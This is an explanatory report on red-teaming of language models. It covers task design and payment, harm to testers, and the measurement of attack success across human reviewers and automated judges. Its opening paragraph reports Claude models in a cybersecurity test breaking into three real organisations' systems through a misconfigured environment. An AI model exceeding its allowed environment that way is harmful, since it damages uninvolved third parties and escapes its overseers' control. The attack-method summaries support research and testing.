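Outsourced testing can also harm organisations that have no part in it. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, as Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environment of Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left a connection open. Anthropic said neither company had known about it. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the invented target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and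 it was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the misconfiguration and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", as Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. It promised stricter checks on infrastructure run by outside testing partners, while Irregular carried out its own investigation. By 10 September Anthropic had found a fourth case of a model entering outside systems without permission, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. Anthropic said the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks in the three July cases, but the tests had run without them.

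## How a red-teaming task is written and paid

A red-teaming task gives contractors a goal and usually a list of risks to explore. It may include examples and limits on what they may try. The company also decides which interface they use, how much time they get, how they report failures and how they are paid. All of these choices affect which failures the company finds.

Anthropic's 2022 project with 324 US crowdworkers is a good one to examine because Ganguli and colleagues published almost everything about it, including what they thought was missing.

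### Anthropic's task, part by part

Anthropic told workers to hold an open-ended conversation with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". The researchers considered harm too complex and subjective to define, so they let workers apply their own standards. Workers got a few example topics rather than a list of risks to cover. They were also asked to avoid obvious profanity, keep each attack to one topic and leave out personal information about themselves.

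Before each attack, the worker wrote a short plan. The researchers hoped this would encourage people to think of something original and stick to it. The plans also recorded what each worker intended, and the researchers later scored them for harmfulness to check whether some models had received more harmful attacks than others.

The worker then exchanged messages with the model. The researchers asked for four exchanges but didn't enforce this, and most conversations had one to four. At the end, the worker rated their own success from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). By this measure about 35% of attacks succeeded, although people who later reviewed a sample often disagreed about what counted as success. The researchers also asked how harmful the answers were and how easily someone could act on them, but they saw no clear signal in the replies and didn't report them. Each paid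 task consisted of five conversations, typically on different topics, and workers could do more than one task.

Workers did not know which model they were attacking. The researchers assigned them at random to one of twelve models, covering four types in three sizes. One type was a plain language model, and another had been shown examples of good behaviour. A third produced sixteen answers and showed the worker only the two that a preference model rated least harmful. The fourth had gone through RLHF. Without random assignment, a model that faced the best attackers would look weaker than it was. About 50 people wrote most of the attacks, so random assignment could still leave some imbalance. The researchers therefore also adjusted their figures for each worker's skill, and the main results held.

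The largest of the models shown examples of good behaviour received 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks, because the researchers wanted to use its conversations to train their preference model.

This open design left gaps in the attacks that workers tried. Although the models had been trained partly on Python code, Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for a harmful program. Anthropic staff who tested informally also found a successful type of attack that was missing from the crowd's data. The researchers could have told workers that code was worth trying, but they had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity, and admitted that they didn't know how much guidance was right. They also suggested letting workers flag attacks whose answers only an expert could judge, which would be a small addition to the report form.

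### Why workers saw two answers

After every message, the worker picked the more harmful of two answers. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so the second answer gave the worker another chance to catch a failure, with a little more reading but no extra writing. If a message has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer each time, the chance that at least one of two answers is harmful is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

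Ganguli and colleagues say that showing workers two answers to each message doubles the speed at which they find failures, which is about right when failures are rare. The gain is smaller when failures are common, since a 50% chance only rises to 75%. There is no gain if the message alone determines whether the model fails. Success rates are also probably higher with two answers than in a test where people see one answer at a time.

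The choice between the two answers is useful for training too. When a worker marks one of two answers to the same message as worse, the researchers get a pair in which only the answers differ, which they can use to train a preference model. A report of a single bad answer wouldn't show them what the model should have written instead. Even an unsuccessful attack produces a pair, but some of these pairs are of little use because a worker who sees two equally polite refusals has to choose more or less at random.

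### Open and structured instructions

A company that wants particular risks tested can specify them. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, describe a system that Google DeepMind and Google researchers used to write different instructions for every conversation. Software fills a template with up to five items:

- the rule the tester should try to make the model break
- how hard to push, at one of three levels
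- a situation to act out, such as looking for information or entertainment
- a topic, which testers choose themselves before they start
- for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group, such as Asian women

A tester might spend one conversation casually asking for entertainment while trying to get the model to make a hateful remark about Asian women. In the next, the same tester might try as hard as possible to get dangerous medical advice. After each conversation, testers reported whether the model had broken the assigned rule or any other, and which groups had come up.

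In January 2024, a group of 225 testers held 8,360 of these conversations with a Google model. The conversations averaged about 16 turns, several times as many as most of Anthropic's. Testing took 1,614 hours, or nearly 12 minutes per conversation. Anthropic's crowdworkers could finish at least ten conversations an hour, or one every six minutes or less.

Because the software combined the items at random, the researchers could look for patterns that nobody had asked the testers about. They found no significant difference between races, or between genders, in how often the model produced hate or stereotypes. When they looked at race and gender together in exploratory tests, however, the model was more likely to produce this material about some, but not all, groups of women of colour. Testers who chose their own topics might not have attacked each combination often enough to show this.

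This kind of analysis can become expensive. Four races and two genders make eight combinations, so collecting 100 conversations about each means collecting 800. Comparing five age groups within each combination as well would raise the total to 4,000. The company can add an item without collecting more conversations if it doesn't expect the item to interact with the others. But testers can only keep so many instructions in mind, and Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five.

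Structured instructions might make testers all do the same thing. To test this, the researchers took up to 4,000 conversations each from STAR, Anthropic's 2022 project and the 2023 DEF CON event, and sorted them into 20 themes. They concluded that open instructions do not give broader coverage. Their counts seem to support only the weaker claim that structured instructions let a company control where testers look, without making them look more widely. The three largest themes contain 56% of the STAR conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's, so STAR was, if anything, slightly more concentrated. But the researchers had chosen all three of STAR's largest themes, which were bias against women, racism and medical advice, while Anthropic's testers had drifted towards malicious acts, explicit stories and crime.

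The researchers also included conversations that real users of a Google model had flagged as undesirable. About 30% of those concerned advice and recommendations, compared with roughly 1% of STAR's and even fewer of Anthropic's. Some difference is expected, because users may flag an answer for being useless rather than harmful. But the gap suggests that testers given either kind of instruction miss some of what annoys or harms people in ordinary use.

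STAR also tested whether the demographic group of testers and raters affects the results. Testers targeted their own group in half of the relevant conversations and another group in the rest, and their success rates did not differ significantly. Group membership mattered more among raters. Those from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. For raters outside the group, the paper's text gives 30% but its table gives 39%, so the size of the difference is uncertain, although it was statistically significant in the paper's test. When two raters disagreed strongly, a third read both of their explanations before deciding. Agreement among the raters was still moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

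The three projects used different models and workers in different years, so comparing them doesn't prove that structured instructions are better. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that specialists may find it harder to use their knowledge when they must follow a template, and suggest offering it as a starting point.

### How much the wording matters

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the instructions by changing them and keeping everything else the same, with models as the attackers. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 using people and 190 automated, and identified thirteen ways the instructions differed.

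| What varies | Range in earlier work | In the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity of the risk | Any harmful behaviour, to one field such as medicine | Varied deliberately |
| Length | One line, to several hundred words | Measured afterwards |
| Examples | None, to complete worked attacks | Measured afterwards |
| Definitions of harm | None, to many categories with criteria for each | Measured afterwards |
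| Testers' expertise | No requirement, to licensed professionals | Fixed |
| Target | Text chatbot, to an agent already in use | Five models, same kind of access |
| Rules of conduct | Forbidden actions, to orders to ignore ethics | Kept from the original instructions |
| Division of work | One prompting role, to separate prompting, judging and reporting | Fixed |
| Evaluation | Yes-or-no flag afterwards, to a score that guides the next attempt | Fixed |
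| Report format | Free text, to a compulsory template | Fixed |
| Time and other limits | Thirty minutes, to two weeks | Fixed |
| Timing | Everyone together, to each tester working alone | Fixed |
| Incentives | Fixed pay or prizes, to appeals to help AI safety | Not applicable |

The researchers then took five sets of real instructions written for people, including Anthropic's from 2022 and Meta's for attacking chatbots. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of specificity, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version covered the whole category, the narrower one covered loss of life, and the most specific covered instructions for making one particular poison.

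The same open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each version. The attacks failed as written, so the researchers used an automated method to refine them. They then aimed the attacks at five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total, and got usable results from 20,812. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each answer out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a successful attack.

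Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with broad instructions, 16.1% with moderately specific ones and 17.3% with the most specific. The pattern varied by category. For physical harm and autonomy, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Feffer and colleagues think specific instructions help the attacker focus, but lower its success rate when they direct it toward something the target guards closely. On the heavily guarded GLM-5.2, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and about 5% with more specific ones.

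The length of the instructions had the clearest statistical effect. Attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time with short instructions, 14.9% with medium ones and 19.2% with long ones. After the researchers adjusted for the target, the type of harm and the original instructions, short instructions did best. They suggest that a short text leaves the attacker free to use what it already knows and a long one gives it plenty of material, while a medium one restricts it without helping much. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

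Including examples in the instructions raised the attack success rate from 14.4% to 21.7%, while including definitions of harm lowered it from 18.7% to 15.1%. The researchers suggest that an attacker can imitate an example, whereas a formal definition may trigger a refusal.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. The researchers assigned the level of specificity, but whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original texts it came from. Those texts also differed in many other ways, which could explain the results. The researchers found the same main patterns when they repeated the tests with a more capable model as the attacker and as a target. However, the new tests used the same five texts, so they have the same weakness.

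The type of harm named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as the choice of target. A typical change in the type of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target multiplied them by about 1.31. But the four properties of the instructions together explained only about 6% of the variation in results.

The largest limitation is that no people took part, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. Contractors may not respond as the models did. An attacking model may refuse to continue after reading a definition of harm, while a person might use the same definition to recognise a failure they would otherwise miss. People also get bored, skip long instructions and worry about whether an attack is decent. An example that helps a model could lead many tired contractors to submit variations of it.

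Even so, the study is a good reason to be careful with published success rates. Feffer and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret a rate without the instructions that produced it, and that an exercise can't show that a model is free of harms the instructions left out. A developer that doesn't want to publish its instructions could at least describe them under the headings in the table.

### What the lists of risks leave out

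Someone also has to decide which risks go into the instructions. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a paper presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who had built red-teaming datasets and 10 who had reused them. These datasets are collections of attacks that researchers can run on a model.

People who reused a dataset mostly accepted its definition of harm but used their own judgement when choosing what to sample. One took mainly requests for illegal advice because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Another removed 100 copyright items from a well-known dataset because he disagreed with the labels. People who built their own lists made similar choices. One team collected social stigmas from publications and by asking people, then kept those that looked reasonable to the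 team and to people living in the United States.

Of two participants who used real conversations, one fixed 22 categories before testing, while the other read the conversations and sorted them into six types of risk. Fixed categories make a test easier to plan and repeat, but unexpected failures may not fit them. Categories drawn from the conversations can include such failures, though they depend more on who sorts them.

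Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe three things that these datasets tend to overlook, one of which is the context in which people will use the model. One participant struggled to decide whether questions about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he did his research. Another found that a model answered the same question about phones and eyesight with a harsh warning in English but casually dismissed the concern in Chinese. When a test isn't written for a particular place or language, the person judging such answers has little basis for a decision.

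The datasets also contain few long conversations. Nineteen of the 22 participants worked on single messages and the answers to them. The school nurse in the earlier invented example needed six messages to get her meal plan, so a single-message test would have missed it.

Participants rarely asked who might be at risk. They tended to think about a general user rather than consider children or older people separately, and most had no particular criteria for choosing who judged the results. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

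These interviews are limited evidence about AI companies. Fifteen of the participants were PhD students, only three came from industry, and all had trained in computer science. A human-data team with a budget for clinicians and long conversations may do better, but it could still make the same mistakes if it starts from a public list of risks and never asks who will use the product.

### What each payment rule rewards

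Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, regardless of how long the attacks took or how clever they were, so faster workers earned more per hour. This rewards short conversations and reusable ideas, and Ganguli and colleagues connect it with the repetitive attacks that some workers submitted. Paying by the task does make costs predictable, and if pay doesn't depend on success, workers have no financial reason to exaggerate their ratings.

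Payment per success, as in a contest or bug bounty, gives testers a reason to keep trying after failed attempts, but it also encourages them to choose the easiest target that qualifies. A $200 prize pays $10 an hour for a failure expected to take twenty hours to find, and $100 an hour for one expected to take two. Weidinger and colleagues warn that rewarding easily identified harms worsens testers' tendency to concentrate on familiar weaknesses. They mention an alternative from earlier research, basing the reward on the importance of the discovery, but knew of nobody who had applied it to people attacking generative AI. Any payment for success also requires an independent judge, because testers who rated their own work would be setting their own pay.

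Weidinger and colleagues paid STAR's participants for their time, at or above the local living wage, so that nobody had a reason to rush. Paying for time suits long conversations and searches for failures that may not exist, since a tester who finds nothing all afternoon still gets paid. But a slow or idle worker earns as much as a careful one, so somebody has to check the work. Paying for time can also cost more per conversation. At the $20 an hour Anthropic paid on Upwork, a 12-minute conversation would cost $4, compared with $1.50 to $1.90 at its Mechanical Turk rates.

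Hourly pay may partly explain why STAR's conversations were longer than Anthropic's, but the STAR researchers also asked for 10 to 15 turns, so we can't tell from the comparison how much pay contributed. None of these studies tested this by giving the same task to similar people under different payment rules. A company could also pay for time and add a bonus for each failure that nobody had reported before, but it would then have to decide which failures were new.

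Anthropic hired all of its attack reviewers through Upwork and paid them by the hour. Online safety specialists had advised the researchers to pay for time rather than set quotas, because quotas add to the stress of reading harmful material.

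## The effect of the work on the people who do it

Anthropic's advisers drew largely on experience with content moderators, who review online posts and decide which to remove. Much of the evidence on how harmful material affects the people paid to look at it also comes from moderation, because researchers began studying red teamers only recently. Zhang, Milton and colleagues wrote in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) that few if any studies in their field had examined red teaming, and that confidentiality agreements often hid the practice. Their group included staff from OpenAI and Microsoft.

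### How red teaming differs from moderation

Unlike moderators, who judge material that other people have made, red teamers have to help create it. One red teamer suggested a motto for the profession: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Gillespie and colleagues describe a tester who plays an adversary, such as a harasser or a terrorist, plans what that person would try, and then judges how harmful the model's answer is. Some testers first study real hate groups to imitate them. Others play a vulnerable user, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice.

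Testers who are good at the job spend their days thinking of ways to hurt others, and they see more harmful answers than less skilled testers do. Gillespie and colleagues warn of moral injury, the distress that comes from acting against one's own moral code. They compare it with the experience of undercover police officers, who sometimes lose their sense of who they are. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) adds poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to the possible harms. These are good reasons to expect a problem, but they don't show how common it is.

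Some figures exist for moderators. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines for *I've Seen Enough* (2025). The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. On standard questionnaires, 26% had scores indicating probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and nearly half had scores indicating probable depression.

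The PTSD figure is probably too high. The researchers gave the same questionnaire to 19 moderators around Seattle, and five scored above the cutoff, but trained interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one of the 19. Interviewers still rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe than those of 26 data labellers and technical support workers whose jobs did not involve disturbing material. The moderators were also about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, although the groups were too small for the exact ratio to be reliable.

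In the international group, moderators who saw disturbing material for more hours a day did not have significantly worse symptoms after the researchers accounted for other features of the job. Earlier surveys had found more distress with more exposure, so the effect of longer exposure is unsettled. Moderators who had told fewer people about their work had worse symptoms of both PTSD and depression. This finding is relevant to companies that make their testers sign confidentiality agreements, though people who feel bad may simply talk less.

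These results for moderators may not carry over to red teamers, and could overstate or understate the harm to them. Moderators can go through hundreds or thousands of items a day, including images and videos of real abuse. The red teamers in Google's STAR project held about five text conversations an hour, and the harm in them was mostly invented. Red teamers also know roughly what is coming because they asked for it. But they might feel responsible for the material, which moderators have no reason to feel.

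### What Anthropic did, and how its workers felt

Anthropic gave the attackers in its 2022 project less protection than the people who later reviewed the attacks. Attackers chose their own subjects and got specific warnings about what they might see. Ganguli and colleagues also suggested that they take walks, limit their hours and occasionally switch to less harmful tasks. The researchers thought reading other people's attacks could be riskier, so they kept that job for a small group from Upwork whom they knew better. These reviewers could preview each conversation and skip it. They also shared a Slack channel with each other and the researchers, who were in touch every day.

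The researchers initially sent reviewers a wellbeing survey after every ten tasks (100 conversations). On a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"), reviewers averaged 1.73 for feeling attentive and 1.33 for feeling active, but only 0.31 for upset and 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid. One reviewer called the tasks "so fun".

The survey was optional and drew 49 responses from a pool of 15 people. Anyone who hated the work could ignore the survey or leave. The average can also hide a few very bad days. If all 49 responses included an answer to this question, an average of 0.31 means the scores add up to about 15 points, which could be fifteen reports of feeling slightly upset or about four of feeling very upset. Ganguli and colleagues write that the attackers also enjoyed themselves, but the published ratings cover only the reviewers, a small part of the workforce.

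They also didn't compare reviewers who had the previews and the chat with reviewers who had neither. Even if the reviewers were in good spirits, the safeguards may have contributed little to that.

### Distress after 45 minutes

A later experiment found clearer signs of harm. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 South Koreans who had studied at universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans look down on as less able. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, repeat stereotypes about their group, and filled in questionnaires before and after.

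Participants' distress and negative feelings rose, and both effects were large by the usual statistical standards. They also became more conscious of stigma and rated their group's standing lower, though their own self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame, or a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

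Fourteen of the 20 nevertheless said that 45 minutes was too short, and participants said that protecting others gave them a sense of agency. People can evidently find this work absorbing while suffering from it, so an enthusiastic comment like the one Anthropic received is poor evidence that a worker is fine.

The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of red teaming from the effect of spending 45 minutes thinking about discrimination. The researchers had also asked applicants about their past discomfort over these stereotypes, so the participants may have been more sensitive than most people. No participants reported lasting distress.

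Kim and colleagues took more precautions than a vendor is likely to. They turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. Participants could stop at any time on full pay. After the task they got a short breathing exercise, a debriefing and details of free counselling. But everyone got the same protection, so the study can't show which parts helped. Participants also filled in the second set of questionnaires before the breathing exercise, so their answers can't reflect its effect.

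This makes it hard for companies to decide whom to recruit. In the STAR project, belonging to a targeted group mattered more among raters than among attackers, so a company could ask members of the group to judge the answers and have other people write the attacks. That might not spare group members much distress, because reading the answers may be the painful part.

### Protections that researchers have tested

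Much of the advice on protecting testers has not yet been tested with them. Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure, a supportive team and training in how to cope. Gillespie and colleagues place more emphasis on contact with others who do the same job and call for research on whether such measures work.

At least one protection for moderators has experimental support. Das, Dang and Lease, whose work Ganguli and colleagues consulted, reported in 2020 that image-blurring software reduced moderators' exposure while they still worked quickly and accurately. Red teamers who work with images could probably use something similar. It would help less with text, since testers have to read an answer before they can grade it. Anthropic's preview button is the nearest equivalent for text, but if reviewers use it to skip the worst conversations, the company gets the fewest judgements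 on the failures it most needs to understand.

Nobody used the on-call therapists at the 2023 DEF CON event, and the organisers took this as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may need help and not ask for it. Employees may fear for their jobs, or their targets may leave them no time to seek help. An employer that monitors its testers' mental health may also create evidence against itself.

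### Low status inside companies

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Most of their organisations offered no formal psychological support, and testers relied on each other or put up with the strain. One said they had to take responsibility for their own mental health. Images and videos were especially hard on the people who labelled them.

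The red teams also tended to be small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers worked against seventeen senior engineers defending the system. Another team consisted of four part-time interns.

One woman said her team had moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Men who were uncomfortable with the work, including one who told her it had affected his sex life, had left or moved to other tasks. She said managers gradually gave the work to women because they thought women were more stable and less likely to quit. Ren and colleagues present this as a gendered division of labour, but it rests mainly on her account of one workplace, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women. The allegation is serious, and researchers should check it with a larger survey.

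The sample has other limits. The researchers recruited people through social networks and asked them to suggest others, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. Five were university researchers and only two worked for outsourcing firms. The interviews show that these conditions exist in some Chinese organisations, but they are weak evidence of what the work is like for a contractor whom an American vendor has hired to test Claude or ChatGPT.

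### Insecure work and monitoring

Contractors can also suffer from working conditions unrelated to harmful content. bianet, a news site based in Turkey, interviewed a communications specialist, whom it called Victoria, who had evaluated AI output for a leading laboratory through a talent broker. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she could not get paid for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at about the same time. Victoria's paid work fell from twenty hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks, and she spent much of her remaining time refreshing her screen, unpaid, in case a task appeared. Team leaders rarely answered questions about changing instructions, and her colleagues worried that one bad rating would end their contracts.

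Another worker, Deniz, had spent two years on a project for the Russian company Yandex when he and the rest of his team of about 30 learned by email that it was over. He otherwise thought the company's team leaders were good.

Both people are anonymous, and bianet describes neither as a red teamer. It also doesn't name Victoria's broker, so nobody can check her story with the company. Bianet reports that researchers at Utrecht University have linked unpredictable work to anxiety and burnout in low-paid crowdworkers, which makes the accounts more believable. These pressures may be milder for a lawyer who does this work in slow months than for someone who depends on it for rent.

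bianet also cites research by the American Psychological Association in which monitored employees were nearly twice as likely to report that their job harmed their mental health. Monitoring may be only part of the reason, since employers who watch their staff closely may also treat them badly in other ways. Vendors do have a reason to monitor, since some of Mercor's contractors had let AI do their work.

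### Lawsuits and employment law

The outcome of several American lawsuits depends on whether these workers are employees or independent contractors. Unlike contractors, employees generally have a right to a minimum wage and overtime pay. A vendor that misclassifies employees as contractors may owe them money, including for time spent waiting for tasks.

Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims of this kind, bianet reports. The workers had also complained of intrusive screen monitoring and of psychological harm from evaluating disturbing content. The settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true, and it is unclear whether a judge has approved it. Surge AI faces class-action claims of wage theft and misclassification. The lawsuits against Mercor described earlier are mainly about privacy and data security, so they are unlikely to resolve whether a vendor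 must protect its testers from harmful material.

A claim for psychological harm has some medical support. The American diagnostic manual for mental disorders counts repeated exposure to details of traumatic events through a screen as a possible cause of PTSD only if the exposure is part of a person's work. Content moderators have used this criterion in lawsuits against their employers, as Gillespie and colleagues note. Red teamers might find it harder to use, particularly if a chatbot made up the traumatic events.

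The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires member states to presume that people working through a digital platform are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them. The platform then has to prove otherwise. The directive also bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, which might complicate using software to monitor testers for distress.

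Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, so it is too early to know what the rules will do for AI contractors. Vendors may well argue that they are not platforms as the directive defines the term. The directive also covers only work done in the EU.

### Whether bad conditions produce bad data

There is much more evidence of harm to the workers than of harm to the quality of their work, though it seems obvious that tired, anxious or hurried people would do worse. None of these studies varied working conditions and then checked the accuracy of the results. A vendor could do so fairly cheaply by giving similar contractors different time limits and scoring them on items whose correct answers it already knows.

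So far, the evidence is only suggestive. One of the Korean participants began to accept the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them, and a tester in that state might stop reporting failures. Victoria's shorter time limits and unanswered questions could easily have led to careless ratings, but bianet had no way to measure whether they did.

Pressure from managers has a more direct effect on what a company learns. One of Ren's interviewees said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another interviewee and his colleagues found that they could pause the sensors feeding an AI weather system, and furious leaders ordered them to stop the attacks. Better pay and therapy might have made that order easier to bear, but the team would still have had to stop looking for flaws.

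## How testers and reviewers decide whether an attack succeeded

When the chatbot gave the school nurse in the invented example her meal plan, one reviewer counted the response as a failure and another marked it safe. Any attack success rate depends on how a company settles hundreds of disagreements like this one.

### Compliance and harm

A reviewer has to decide whether the model did what the tester asked and whether the result could hurt anyone, and the answers can differ. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that agreed to give instructions for a bomb but then produced a recipe for a sauce. In another case, a model wrote the fake news story it was asked for, but the story was about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, and nobody would have believed it.

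Wan and colleagues define success differently depending on the severity of the request. For weapons, hacking and serious violence, an attack succeeds if the model complies and offers steps, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news and insults, the text must plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes and labelled fiction don't count. This means that some attacks counted as successes in the most serious categories produce only harmless nonsense. It is still a sensible compromise, because reviewers can't safely test a bomb recipe, and a model that gives bad instructions now may give better ones after an upgrade.

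### Measuring agreement

The usual check on reviewers is to give several of them the same transcripts and count how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead when successes are rare, because reviewers who mark nearly everything as a failure will agree most of the time without reading carefully. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

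Suppose two reviewers each mark 10 of 100 transcripts as successes, but only 5 transcripts are marked by both. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, so their agreement is 90%. If each had picked 10 at random, the chance of both marking a given transcript would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance of neither marking it would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each reviewer had marked half the transcripts as successes, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappas from campaigns with very different success rates are therefore hard to compare.

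Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 transcripts from Anthropic's 2022 project on the same 0-to-4 scale the attackers had used. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.32 among the three reviewers and the original attacker. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as successes and lower ratings as failures. Part of that rise probably comes from the measure itself, because the standard version of Fleiss's kappa gives a disagreement between 3 and 4 the same weight as one between 0 and 4.

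Agreement on the yes-or-no ratings rose to 0.55 when the attacker's rating was left out. Attackers are judging their own work, so their disagreement with the reviewers isn't surprising. The reviewers also shared a Slack channel, which may have brought their standards closer together. Even so, Ganguli and colleagues called the agreement "poor to fair".

OpenAI's screened InstructGPT labellers, who were ranking answers, agreed with each other 73% of the time. If two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, 73% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46, close to Anthropic's yes-or-no figure.

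Combining several people's labels helps somewhat. In a 2020 OpenAI project on summaries, taking the most common choice among three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each labeller had a 72% chance of matching the researchers on every item, independently of the others, the combined choice would have matched about 81% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that labellers tended to disagree with the researchers on the same items, and adding labellers can't remove that kind of disagreement.

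Agreement also varies with the type of harm. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, compares people's labels with those of an AI judge and reports a kappa of 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous requests. A single agreement figure for a whole campaign can hide categories where the labels are much less reliable.

### Eight judges on the same answers

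Companies and researchers often use a program to decide whether an attack succeeded, and each program applies its own criteria for harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to see where those criteria came from. Sixty-six reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, and most of the rest borrowed one from earlier work or let the judging model determine what was harmful. Only 13 papers used human annotation.

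The researchers then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They ran two published attack methods on two of Meta's older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using the same 520 harmful requests each time. They gave all 2,080 answers to eight judges taken from the papers they had reviewed: a list of refusal phrases, three safety classifiers, and four sets of instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first author also labelled the 1,040 answers from the weaker attack, without seeing the judges' verdicts.

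The table shows the results for those 1,040 answers. "Missed" answers are those the author marked as successes and the program didn't, and "false alarms" are the reverse.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Kappa with the author | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
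| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

The lowest and highest success rates, 1.9% and 7.7%, come from the same 520 Llama 3 answers. All eight programs agreed on most of the 1,040 answers, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers the author had marked as successes. OpenAI Moderation matched the author on 92% of the answers, despite its kappa of 0.21. A program that rejected every answer would have matched her on 95%, with a kappa of zero.

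Two of the judges give opposite results on which model is weaker. The HarmBench classifier rates Llama 2 as more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation shows the reverse, also by more than a factor of two. The author's labels show little difference, and each of the other six programs puts the two models within one percentage point of each other. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, so the HarmBench gap may be due to chance.

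The two gaps have different causes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes the author had marked for Llama 3, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. This partly reflects different standards for what counts as misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the author had marked as failures. At least 32 of them appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, and should not have been flagged. OpenAI Moderation scores the answer without the request, and it seems to have reacted to the mention of a bomb in a refusal to help build one.

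The success rate also depends on the score a researcher chooses as the cutoff. In one case, a GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5 for the same models and attacks. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

All the human labels came from one person, which is the study's main weakness. She wrote her criterion after a pilot round, and the judge with the highest kappa may just reflect her view of harm. A second annotator would have shown how much people disagree on the 112 hard cases. The study also used English requests from one dataset. Because the four sets of GPT-4o instructions differed in several ways, the study can't show that stating criteria caused the better match. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as a reference point and don't claim they are the truth.

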